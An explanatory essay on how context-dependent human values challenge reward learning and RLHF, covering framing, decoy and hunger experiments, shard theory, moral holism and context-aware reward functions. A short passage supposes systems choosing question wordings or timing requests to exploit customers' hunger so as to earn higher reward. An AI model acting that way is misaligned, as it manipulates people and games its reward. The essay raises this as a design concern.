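# Context-dependent human values and reward learning: how serious an obstacle for AI alignment?

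## Reward learning and the argument from context

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their behaviour, their choices between options or their corrections. These methods produce a reward function, which scores each situation or outcome by how good it is. An AI system then acts to achieve a high total score. Developers use these methods because nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about. One long-standing objection is that people have no single set of wants to infer, because what they value varies with context.

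*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives a simple hypothetical case in which a change of context causes problems for a robot helping in a kitchen. While the stove is off, the robot can pass straight over it to reach the counter. Once the stove heats up, the robot should keep its distance, staying farther away the hotter the stove gets.

An example with invented numbers shows how a learned reward fails here. Suppose the robot scores a route as minus its length, minus a weight *w* times its closeness to the stove, and learns *w* from its owner's choices. The route over the stove has length 1 and closeness 1, and the route around it has length 2 and closeness 0. During training the stove is always cold, and the owner always picks the short route. A weight of zero fits those choices perfectly, giving the short route a score of −1 and the detour −2. Then someone turns the burner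 to high. The owner now wants the detour, which would need a weight above 1, but the robot's scores haven't changed, so it moves its arm over the flame. The owner's choices were all sincere and the weight fit them perfectly, but none of them were made with the stove hot.

Forsey-Smerek and her co-authors think the owner's values did not change. In their account, the owner ranks safety above efficiency throughout, and the heat only alters how much distance from the stove matters for safety. This is a fixed value that calls for different acts in different circumstances. A context-dependent value would itself change in content or weight between contexts, as it would if the owner cared less about safety itself whenever guests were waiting. In this debate, "context" includes the circumstances of a choice, the other options, the wording of the question, the chooser's state and role, and the period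 in which they live.

### From choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from observed behaviour. The kitchen robot would watch its owner carry pans, record each situation and movement, and search for the reward the owner appears to be pursuing. It could instead copy the movements directly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when the system has to outperform the people it learns from. Copying is also fragile, because a system that has only learned which movement goes with which situation has little basis for choosing a movement in a new one.

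The most far-reaching version of the idea is called ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here equivalent to a reward function) that captures "what humans care about". A system that maximised this function well could do better for people than they could do for themselves. The objection from context is much more serious for this ambitious project than for the modest one, because a reward for one kitchen only has to be right about kitchens.

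Reward learning for language models usually uses preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the standard procedure, RLHF, into three steps. First, developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs. Next, they fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

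The second step needs an assumption about how rewards show up in choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. Training fits the rewards to the observed choices, so if people preferred A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward for A ends up about 1 higher than the reward for B.

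A Bradley–Terry fit estimates how much better A is than B from how often people choose it, which can mislead. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always recognises actions of type A as worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this in only 40% of cases and otherwise takes them to be worth 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A 60% of the time, and the fit puts A ahead by about 0.4. Yet B is worth 4 on average even if every overlooked case counts as zero.

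The formula also has no term for the situation in which the person chose. Developers can include the situation in the descriptions of A and B so that the reward can depend on it. Anything they leave out that affected the judgement is hidden context, because the learner's data doesn't include it.

### Reward plus planner

People often fail to do what best serves their own aims, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to reward. Most IRL methods allow for this by assuming that people choose well apart from random mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, object that people also err systematically, for instance through short-sightedness or risk aversion. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included.

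Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, illustrated the point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020). Offered one chocolate in thirty days or two in thirty-one, a person may well prefer to wait for the two. Thirty days later, when one chocolate is available immediately, the same person takes it. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and in the two-part model it belongs to the planner. A learner that allows only for random mistakes cannot describe this behaviour well, because the person takes the single chocolate every time, so it will tend to infer that the person wanted to choose that way. The two-part model avoids this error only with further assumptions, because behaviour alone does not reveal the reward.

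The planner works from beliefs about the world, and these can be wrong too. So when someone's choices change with the context, there are at least three possible explanations. Suppose the owner directs the robot over the stove on Monday and around it on Tuesday, and the burner is on both days. Perhaps the owner cared less about safety on Monday, which would be a difference in the reward. Perhaps the owner was rushed and careless, which would be a planning error. Or perhaps the owner didn't know the burner was on, which would be a lack of knowledge. The robot's records are the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. In the first case the robot should follow each day's wishes, in the second it should probably stick to Tuesday's, and in the third it should mention the burner.

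### The objection in print

Casper and colleagues survey the problems with RLHF and divide them into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They list the objection among the fundamental problems: "An individual human's values are difficult to represent with a reward function."

They start from the standard description of RLHF data, which treats a judgement as the product of a person whose desires fit some reward function, the example shown to that person, and random noise. This description leaves out the circumstances of the judgement. They object that human feedback can depend on contextual factors that the examples cannot easily record, and that people's preferences are intricate, depend on context and change over time. They add that modelling preferences with a reward at all "might be unwarranted".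 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the same assumption, that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, as a premise of much alignment work.

The survey lists as a separate fundamental problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. This problem is easily confused with context-dependence, but disagreement between people would remain a problem even if each person's values were fixed, and an assistant with a single user would still have to deal with context-dependence.

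Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in a fairly weak sense. They call the distinction between fundamental and other problems soft, and they draw it relative to RLHF, so a reward learner that recorded the circumstances of each judgement might avoid the problem of context-dependence. Their survey is good evidence that specialists took the objection seriously in 2023, but it does not estimate how much error context-dependence causes or rank it against the other fundamental problems. Those include people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well, which has more to do with limited knowledge and attention than with shifting values.

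Judging whether a learned reward is right requires knowing what it should match, and the research literature is surprisingly little help with that. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against a list of questions. They found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. They classed 53% as treating values as static, meaning that the values do not change over time or between situations, or that the paper leaves the change unexplained.

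Only that last figure bears on context, and it is the least reliable. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic just 51% of the time, compared with 84% on utility maximisation and 75% on whether a paper defines value. The heavy reliance on preferences is partly to be expected from the sample, because Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, most of them landmarks of learning from human feedback, and gathered work from 2016 to 2024 that cites them. The missing definitions are harder to explain by the choice of sample. Without a definition of values, researchers cannot easily tell whether a change in someone's choices is a change in their values. A method can still work, though, even if the paper describing it leaves values undefined.

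### Learned rewards in current training

When Casper and colleagues wrote, RLHF was the central method for finetuning leading language models. By 2026 it was used alongside other methods. According to *RubricHub* (2026), early alignment methods relied mainly on human comparisons of answers. Next came verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code. Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer, followed for open-ended tasks that no program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges the answer on each criterion and the training system combines the results into a single number.

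The argument from context has little force where outputs can be checked. For example, whether a program passes its tests does not depend on who is asking or what mood they are in. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that even then, someone has to decide what else to reward besides correctness, such as style or length, and by how much.

Training for open-ended tasks still relies fairly directly on human preferences. *C2* (2026) describes reward models as learned proxies for human preferences, and its method uses preference data to train both the component that writes rubrics and the one that applies them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, but it also learns from preference comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats rubrics and DPO as compatible, since developers can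 convert rubric scores into comparisons for DPO to learn from. A rubric makes the criteria visible, unlike a reward model, but it does not establish whether the same criteria, with the same weights, suit every context.

So learned rewards are now one training signal among several, and they are most important for tasks that depend most on values. Their coverage remains a concern. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports that the human annotations behind a preference model typically cover only a limited part of the possible contexts and responses, and that no data directly constrain the model outside that part. The paper uses "context" to mean the prompt, a much narrower sense than the one discussed here. Coverage is unlikely to be better for moods, roles and historical periods that nobody recorded.

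### The argument in five premises

People who press the objection rarely set it out in full. Its conclusion is that context-dependent values are a serious obstacle to aligning AI systems by reward learning, and it seems to need five premises:

1. What people want varies with context.
2. A reward function cannot represent this variation, or a learner cannot recover it from the data available.
3. A reward learned in present contexts misleads in new ones.
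4. The resulting errors are not small beside those that come from planning errors and missing knowledge.
5. The variation is not itself a mistake that a good learner ought to correct.

The second premise combines a strong claim, that no reward function could represent the variation in values, with a much weaker one, that current data leave out the context. A critic needs only one of these claims, but developers could address only the second problem by collecting better data.

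The third premise can hold without the first. The kitchen robot failed in a new context even though, according to Forsey-Smerek and her co-authors, its owner's values had not changed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that fixed reward models degrade when cultural context, task requirements or users' expertise change, and that only retraining or finetuning on new preference data restores their performance. Some of those changes may alter what people value, while others may alter only what serves the values they already have. Such failures are therefore weaker evidence that values depend on context than they first appear.

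The fourth and fifth premises decide whether the obstacle is serious. Without the fourth, the flaw is real but may be too small to worry about. The argument also needs the fifth, because otherwise the variation is just another bias and belongs in the planner, as in the chocolates example.

In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter observed that a person given different life experiences would end up with different values, so observing people in simulated situations could not yield one complete and consistent utility function. The post's author replied that anyone who believed this had good reason to think the framework was doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI system maximises some expected utility. The commenter was less pessimistic, and suggested first learning how people would like to work out their values, then learning the values only from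 lives lived that way. The author thought this could work, but pointed out that it assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go.

The rival view is that context-dependence is a side problem for reward learning, and that the larger problems are that people plan badly and lack knowledge. If so, a learner with a good model of human error and ignorance would account for most of the gap between what people choose and what they want, and only minor variation would remain.

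## Ways in which a value can depend on context

The first premise is trivially true if it means only that what people want changes with context, since people want soup in January and ice cream in July. Reward learning can handle that if one stable preference, for being neither too cold nor too hot, explains both choices. The objection needs the stronger claim that the values themselves vary. A rough test is to compare one person's choices in two contexts while holding fixed everything they care about in the options, everything they know, and how carefully they choose. If the choices still differ, the person's values differ between the contexts. The test is hard to run because nobody has a complete list of what a person cares about, and most of the disputes below are about whether a comparison really held everything fixed.

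The test compares a person with themselves, so it excludes disagreement between people. Change over a lifetime is harder to separate from context dependence, because the same person comes to want something else. But a context-dependent value returns when the context does. Food becomes appealing again each time a person gets hungry, whereas a man who has lost his taste for nightclubs by the age of fifty probably won't regain it by going back to one.

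Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes similar distinctions. His eight criteria for a good theory of human values separately list variation between individuals, changes in values over time, and conflicts between values that a person endorses in different situations. He also suggests that these categories can overlap. When someone works through a moral dilemma until one side feels right, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken, so the order in which a person happens to face dilemmas could determine their lasting values.

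### Circumstances and weights

A fixed value that calls for different acts in different situations, like the kitchen robot owner's concern for safety, can easily be mistaken for a changing one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Mia scores her week by the formula *m* + 12√*h*, where *m* is her money in tens of pounds and *h* is her free hours. Someone offers her £20 for an hour's work, which would add 2 to her score. In a week with 16 free hours, giving one up lowers her score by 12 × (4 − √15), or about 1.5, so she accepts. In a week with only 4 free hours, it lowers her score by 12 × (2 − √3), or about 3.2, so she refuses. Her formula is the same in both weeks, but a free hour adds more to her score when she has few of them. An observer who assumed that an hour is always worth the same to her would mistake this for a change in her values, concluding that she cares more about free time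 in busy weeks.

The weight itself would depend on context only if the number 12 changed while the hours and the pay stayed the same. If it rose to 20 whenever Mia had just been talking to her sister, she would value an hour out of 16 at about 2.5 and turn down an offer that she accepts on other days. That would be a change in value, but a learner that saw only the offers and her answers could not identify the cause.

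Real examples are less tidy. Sotala quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on abortion, which may feel wrong to many people while they think about the fetus and right once they think about the woman. They have learned nothing new and abortion itself hasn't changed, so the shift in attention seems to change how much weight they give each consideration. Haidt also describes how people go back and forth between such intuitions, building a case for each, until one side feels right and they stop. A person might therefore have a fairly stable considered view even while their verdicts swing from minute to minute, and a learner that asked at the wrong minute would miss it.

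### The other options

Economists often test whether choices are consistent without asking what the chooser wants. One standard requirement is that if someone picks *x* when the options are *x* and *y*, adding a third option *z* should not lead them to pick *y*. They may switch to *z*, but *z* has no bearing on how *x* compares with *y*. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that the idea of such a test is confused, because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

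*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes at length one of his examples, in which a guest at a dinner table sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but takes nothing out of decency. If there had been two apples, she could have taken one without being rude. So she picks nothing over the apple when those are the only options, and the apple over nothing when a second apple is available. That breaks the standard requirement, although there is nothing odd about her behaviour.

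Bossert and Suzumura show that a fixed preference can explain the guest's choices once the analyst writes down the norm. They list every pair of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu, and assume that the person picks the best of what remains. For the guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when it is the last one. Suppose she ranks one apple slightly above the other, and both above having nothing. With this same ranking, she takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, because the norm forbids taking it, and takes her favourite when the basket holds two, because she is then free to take either apple or nothing.

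Neumann's *Choosing and Describing* (2007) removes the inconsistency differently, by describing the options more fully. Another of Sen's characters always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, he takes the small one, but when a large piece is added, he switches to the medium. If the descriptions include each piece's rank by size, which is what he goes by, he is choosing the same thing every time.

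These repairs seem right to me, at least for these examples. The guest likes apples and cares about manners at both tables, and the number of apples changes only whether taking one is rude.

The repair by norms can account for any choices, however. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options that leaves at least one option on each menu, so an analyst could assume that a norm forbade whatever the person did not pick from each menu. The explanation is only as good as the independent evidence that the norm exists, which was Sen's original point.

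In another of Sen's examples, the chooser learns something from the menu. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what they expect of the host and the tea party, while their values may well stay the same. Sen's examples are good evidence that choices alone do not reveal values, but they do little to show that values change with the menu.

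The decoy effect is a better candidate. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose between products that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. Some also saw a decoy, which was worse than one of the products but not clearly worse than the other. In an invented example, flat A costs £900 a month and is 40 minutes from work, while flat B costs £1,200 and is 15 minutes away. A decoy that costs £1,300 and is 20 minutes away is worse than B on both counts, but worse than A only on price. Few people choose such a decoy, but Huber and his colleagues found that adding one increased the share of people who chose the product that was clearly better than the decoy.

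Under the usual model of choice, a fixed reward for each option cannot explain why adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose B. When the Bradley–Terry formula is extended to several options, the chance of choosing B is exp(r(B)) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' rewards. A decoy adds a positive term to that sum, so it can only lower B's chance. Manners don't explain the effect either, and the decoy, a third flat, does not change the other two.

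In 2014, however, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the decoy effect typically appears when numbers describe every attribute, and typically not when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. If so, the effect may have more to do with how people compare figures in a table than with what they value in flats or drinks.

### Wording

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that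 all 600 would. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in the original study, 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any individual changing their answer. But if the groups were otherwise alike, disagreement between people cannot explain the gap, and at least half of the respondents would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

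The effect replicates well, though it is smaller. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain option in the positive wording and 41.0% in the negative, a gap of about 33 points compared with 50 in the original. On a second platform, among participants who passed a screening test, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this made no significant difference to the effect.

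*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the effect at about 0.60 standard deviations. It also cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, which found an effect of 0.612 on a similar scale for comparing proportions. Tversky and Kahneman's original result is about 1.05 on that scale, so the effect in the survey is a little under 60% as large.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) replicated and extended earlier work on whether incomplete descriptions explain the effect, and found that completing them does not remove it. This matters because the problem's original wordings may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. If that difference fully explained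 the effect, the two groups would simply have understood different facts.

Not every result of this type has replicated. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated several related problems by Tversky and Kahneman. In one, 84% avoided risk when the outcomes were gains and 56% when they were losses, in line with the original. In another, 90% would buy a theatre ticket after losing $10, but only 77% after losing a ticket they had already bought. A third problem was whether to spend 20 minutes to save $5. The original respondents were more willing when the item cost $15 than when it cost $125. In the replication, 11% were willing for the $15 item and 7% for the $125 item, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

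So wording changes people's choices, and in some problems it does so reliably, even when the outcomes and stated facts stay the same. That meets most of the rough test, but it is still unclear whether people chose equally well both times. A person who saw both versions might stand by only one of the answers, or by neither.

### Bodily state and role

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published an experiment on hunger in which they asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some of the snacks were healthy, such as fruit, and others were not, such as crisps and chocolate bars. The researchers approached some workers just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. They also varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were as follows:

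| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The table shows two effects of hunger. Across each row, people were 30 to 36 points more likely to pick the unhealthy snack if they expected to be hungry when it came. This is sensible, because a chocolate bar satisfies a hungry person more, and people can know this about themselves at any time of day. Down each column, people who were hungry when they chose were 16 to 22 points more likely to pick it, although that hunger would have passed long before they ate. The second effect is a bigger problem for a learner, because the same person gives different instructions about the same future snack depending on when the learner asks. It also looks more like a misjudgement than a change in what the person values. Time of day was used as a proxy for hunger,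 so tiredness may account for some of the difference.

Researchers can control bodily state more tightly in animals. Sotala describes rats that normally dislike and avoid intensely salty tastes. When researchers deprive them of salt, the rats start to want and like it, and they want it before they have tasted any while deprived. He gives fear as a human parallel. A person out alone at night begins to sort the surroundings into dangerous and safe, and a familiar, comfortable route becomes unpleasant.

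Whether these count as changes in value depends on whether "value" means what a person or animal finds attractive or the aim underlying that attraction. The rat's valuation of salt reverses because its body has a constant need for a tolerable level of salt. The walker's liking for the route changes after dark, but the walker still wants to get home unharmed. Bodily states probably change values in the everyday sense of what a person finds attractive, but it is much less clear that they change the person's underlying aims.

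It can also be unclear whether a person's values change with their role. A mother who marks national examinations might give her son's paper the mark it deserves, but at home do nearly anything to help him. We could test whether her values change with the role by asking her at home if examiners should favour their own children. If she says no, she holds a single view about what examiners owe to candidates, and her job only determines when it applies to her. If she sincerely wishes at home that the examiner would cheat, and is just as sincerely appalled by the idea at work, her values do depend on the role. Most people are presumably closer to the first case, but it is easy to think of officials, soldiers or salespeople who are closer to the second.

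### Two psychological accounts

Sotala expects values to vary with context because of what they do in the brain. He starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns to obtain rewards. A reward is something the agent gets in a situation, and the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A kitchen gives a hungry child no reward by itself, but it acquires a high value because it reliably leads to food.

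Sotala proposes that people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and come to value those concepts for their own sake. On this view, the brain stores at least part of the value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries, and human values are mental representations with a "context-sensitive affective gloss". The feeling has to vary with context because a hungry animal should behave differently from a full one. It also spreads by association. Someone who was assaulted on a street may come to feel fear at the thought of walking there again, and a person afraid of snakes may first refuse trips to the zoo and later become anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them to one.

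The salt-deprived rats fit this account well, and so does a survey of American adults in which people's feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it leaves out theories of less emotional moral reasoning, which have correctly predicted some judgements that his framework would not have. He also treats liking as more important than wanting, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

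The account supports the objection from context less than it first seems to. In it, the feelings attached to things like salt, streets and zoos vary, but the sources of reward behind those feelings, such as food, safety and the company of others, could be fairly stable. Sotala therefore suggests that a value learner might start by mapping a person's sources of reward and use them to work out the concepts and feelings that follow.

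Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, makes context more central. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains it using the example of a friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby and pushes the person towards spending time together again. A person has many shards, and those active at a given moment compete to determine what the person does.

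If this is right, a person's behaviour comes from a collection of influences that different situations activate, rather than from a single ranking of outcomes. But shard theory defines values as "contextual influences on decision-making", which makes the first premise true by definition. The interesting question is whether an AI system ought to learn these influences. In an interview on AXRP, Pope said that people endorse some parts of their planning more than others, partly because of feedback from those around them. For example, they want to go on being good people, but would happily take a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python, even if they are now better at Python. The values that people endorse on reflection may be much steadier than the full set of shards, but shard theory by itself does not establish how steady they are.

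A forum post, *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. It agrees that much human learning is tied to context, as when a child who has enjoyed sweet juice comes to reach for the carton. But it argues that shard theory neglects top-down influences, by which conscious goals and plans direct attention and override conditioned responses. Someone drawn to the juice may leave it alone after remembering a diet or realising that the carton belongs to a colleague. Conscious thought can also connect experiences from different settings into one outlook, which tends to make a person's values more coherent. The post adds that most of the concepts in people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them, rather than from rewards they received themselves.

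Shard theorists have a partial answer. The post cites Lawrence Chan's summary of the theory, which allows for more goal-directed shards, such as a "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from the sweet shop before the desire for sweets takes hold. The post replies that if such plans always worked, nobody would need to diet. That is true, but it counts as much against the view that values are steady across contexts as against shard theory. The post describes conscious thought as an occasional interference, and its dieter decides to relax a little on hearing that diets can be bad for mental health. The objection shows that people can sometimes keep their values consistent across contexts, but not how often they do.

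### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued for a stronger claim than any of these psychological ones, which he calls holism about reasons. He holds that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, you might sometimes go to a place because it will be nearly empty, and sometimes stay away for the same reason. He makes the same point about reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue.

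Dancy's claim is about what reasons there are, which is not quite the same as what people want. It still bears on the first premise, because if someone's wants followed such reasons, the features they cared about would not have constant weights, or even constant signs. For example, a learner that gave emptiness a positive score after watching a man choose empty beaches would wrongly predict that he prefers empty parties too.

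Generalists, who think that general principles underlie particular moral judgements, reply that Dancy's description of the reason is incomplete. In their view, the man always wants quiet when he reads and company when he dances, and once the reason is fully described, it no longer switches between counting for and against an act. Neumann argues the same way about the slices of cake. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), argue further that holism is compatible with principles, since a principle can itself state the conditions under which a consideration counts for or against an act.

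Dancy replies that these conditions are not part of the reason. A promise gives someone a reason to act only if nobody forced them to make it, but the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep the promise. It only allows the promise to count as a reason. He also doubts that anyone could complete the list of such conditions. The generalist needs a finite list, and so does anyone who hopes to find a fixed value behind a person's changing choices. The list is short for the man on the beach, but nobody has yet written a complete one for values such as loyalty or fairness.

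## Whether a reward function can include the context

Even without a complete list of conditions, a developer can make the context an input to the reward function and let the learner work out its effects. The function r(s), which scores a situation *s*, becomes r(s, c), which scores *s* in the context *c*. Here *c* contains the recorded facts about the context, such as the heat of the burner, the time of day or whether guests are waiting. The only change to the Bradley–Terry model is that r(A, c) and r(B, c) replace r(A) and r(B).

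Mia's weight on free time rose from 12 to 20 when she had just been talking to her sister. With *m* for her money and *h* for her free hours, as before, the single function *m* + *w*(c)√*h* describes her values in both contexts if *w* is 20 after such a conversation and 12 otherwise. The same method works for anyone who can rank the options within each context, since a developer can combine the rankings into one function. So the strong claim in the second premise, that no reward function could represent the variation, is false as long as the function can take the context as an input.

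The difficulty is in learning a reward function that includes the context. Ten yes-or-no facts about the context can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If a learner needed 20 comparisons to find out what Mia wants in each of them, it would have to ask her 20,480 questions, and with twenty facts there would be over a million contexts. Most of these questions are needed only because the learner treats every context as a separate problem. If each fact just raises or lowers the weight she gives free time by a fixed amount, the learner can cover all 1,024 contexts with eleven numbers, a starting weight and ten adjustments. If every pair of facts can also have a joint effect, it needs 56. These shortcuts fail if the real pattern is more complicated, for example if talking to her sister affects Mia only on weekday evenings when she is tired.

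A learner that assumed nothing about how contexts are related could fit any choices, much as Bossert and Suzumura's lists of forbidden options could. It would also have no basis for predicting choices in a context it had not seen.

### Menus, memories and wordings

Some kinds of context are harder to add than the heat of a burner. If a choice depends on the other options, as it did for Sen's dinner guest, the function needs the whole menu as an input. Ten options can form 1,023 different menus, so the numbers grow as quickly as before. Preference comparisons, the usual data, offer two options at a time, so no number of them can show how a third option, such as a decoy, affects the choice between the first two. Developers would have to collect choices from larger menus.

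Dependence on the past causes a different problem. In reinforcement learning, the standard reward is "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the current state and perhaps the action and the next state. Suppose a host wants a robot to serve both courses of a dinner on matching plates, and does not mind whether they are blue or white. Someone clears the first plates away before the second course, and the robot's state does not include their colour. Let the rewards for using blue and white be *b*₁ and *w*₁ at the first course, and *b*₂ and *w*₂ at the second. The two matching dinners score *b*₁ + *b*₂ and *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the two mismatched dinners score *b*₁ + *w*₂ and *w*₁ + *b*₂. Each pair of scores adds up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both matching dinners score higher than both mismatched ones.

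*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One of its examples has this structure. In another, a robot on a grid should always keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable behaviours better than all the others.

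The obvious remedy is to add the missing information about the past to the state. Once the state includes the colour of the first plates, a reward for matching them is easy to write. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on entire histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. But people usually care about only particular parts of the past, such as a promise they made or a favour they owe, and a developer who knew which parts mattered could record only those.

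It is hard to say how often this limit affects things that people want. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments, and under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. But people's wishes are not random sets of behaviours. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the proof gives one counterexample for each type of task rather than a general account of which tasks are affected.

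In the same paper, Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward is suitable in all of them. An owner might want the same behaviour from a robot in two kitchens, and the robot might still need a different reward in each. One function r(s, c) can hold both rewards if *c* records which kitchen the robot is in. But learning different rewards in different contexts does not by itself show that anyone's values differ between those contexts.

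A reward function can easily include wording as an input. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people chose the certain programme when the text described lives saved, but not when it described deaths. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the original answers, with wording as an input, gives the certain programme a reward 0.94 higher than the gamble's in the first wording and 1.27 lower in the second. These comparisons only determine differences within each wording, so adding 5 to the reward of everything described in terms of lives saved would not change the predicted choices. The data therefore do not determine how an outcome under one wording compares with the same outcome under the other.

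This doesn't matter for a system that only answers questions other people have written. A system that writes the questions or reports the results can raise its score by choosing the wording that earns a higher reward, and the higher reward may be an accident of training. Better data would not fully solve the problem. Suppose developers also measured how pleased people were with each description and found that people preferred hearing about lives saved. There would then be a good reason to reward that wording, but using it would not help any more patients survive.

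The same applies to any context that a system can influence. A shopping assistant whose reward for crisps depends on the customer's hunger has some reason to ask for the order in the late afternoon, when the customer is likely to be hungry. Influence is sometimes welcome, as when a kitchen robot turns off a burner that nobody is using. Developers can remove the incentive by always scoring outcomes in one standard context that the system cannot change, such as a fixed wording. They then have to decide which wording gives the right answer, and they can't determine this from r(s, c), which includes an answer for each context but doesn't rank the answers.

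### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose a way to include the context without learning every context separately. In their view of the kitchen example, heat changes how much the distance from the stove matters, not what the owner values. The effect of heat is the same whether the owner cares mostly about safety or speed, so the robot can learn it once and reuse it when the owner's priorities change.

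Their method has two layers. A base feature φ measures something about the situation on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the robot's distance from the stove. A calibrated feature φ′ takes that measurement together with the full description of the situation, and returns a new number for how well the robot is respecting the feature in those circumstances. In the linear version, the reward is a weighted sum:

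R(s) = θ₁ φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + θ₂ φ′₂(φ₂(s), s) + …

The weights θ represent the trade-offs between features and are the same in every context. The calibrated features contain all the effects of context.

For the simulated users in their experiments, every distance has a calibrated value of 1 when the stove is off. When it is on, the value is (*d* + 1)² + 2(*h* − 1)² − 3, clipped to the range 0 to 1, where *d* is the distance and *h* the heat, both also from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.8, the value is 0.24 on full heat and 0.74 on half heat. At the maximum distance, it is 1 in both cases. With a constant weight of 1 on this feature, the robot would therefore give up as much as 0.76 points of reward from other features to move from 0.8 to the maximum distance when the stove is on full heat, 0.26 on half heat, and nothing when it is off.

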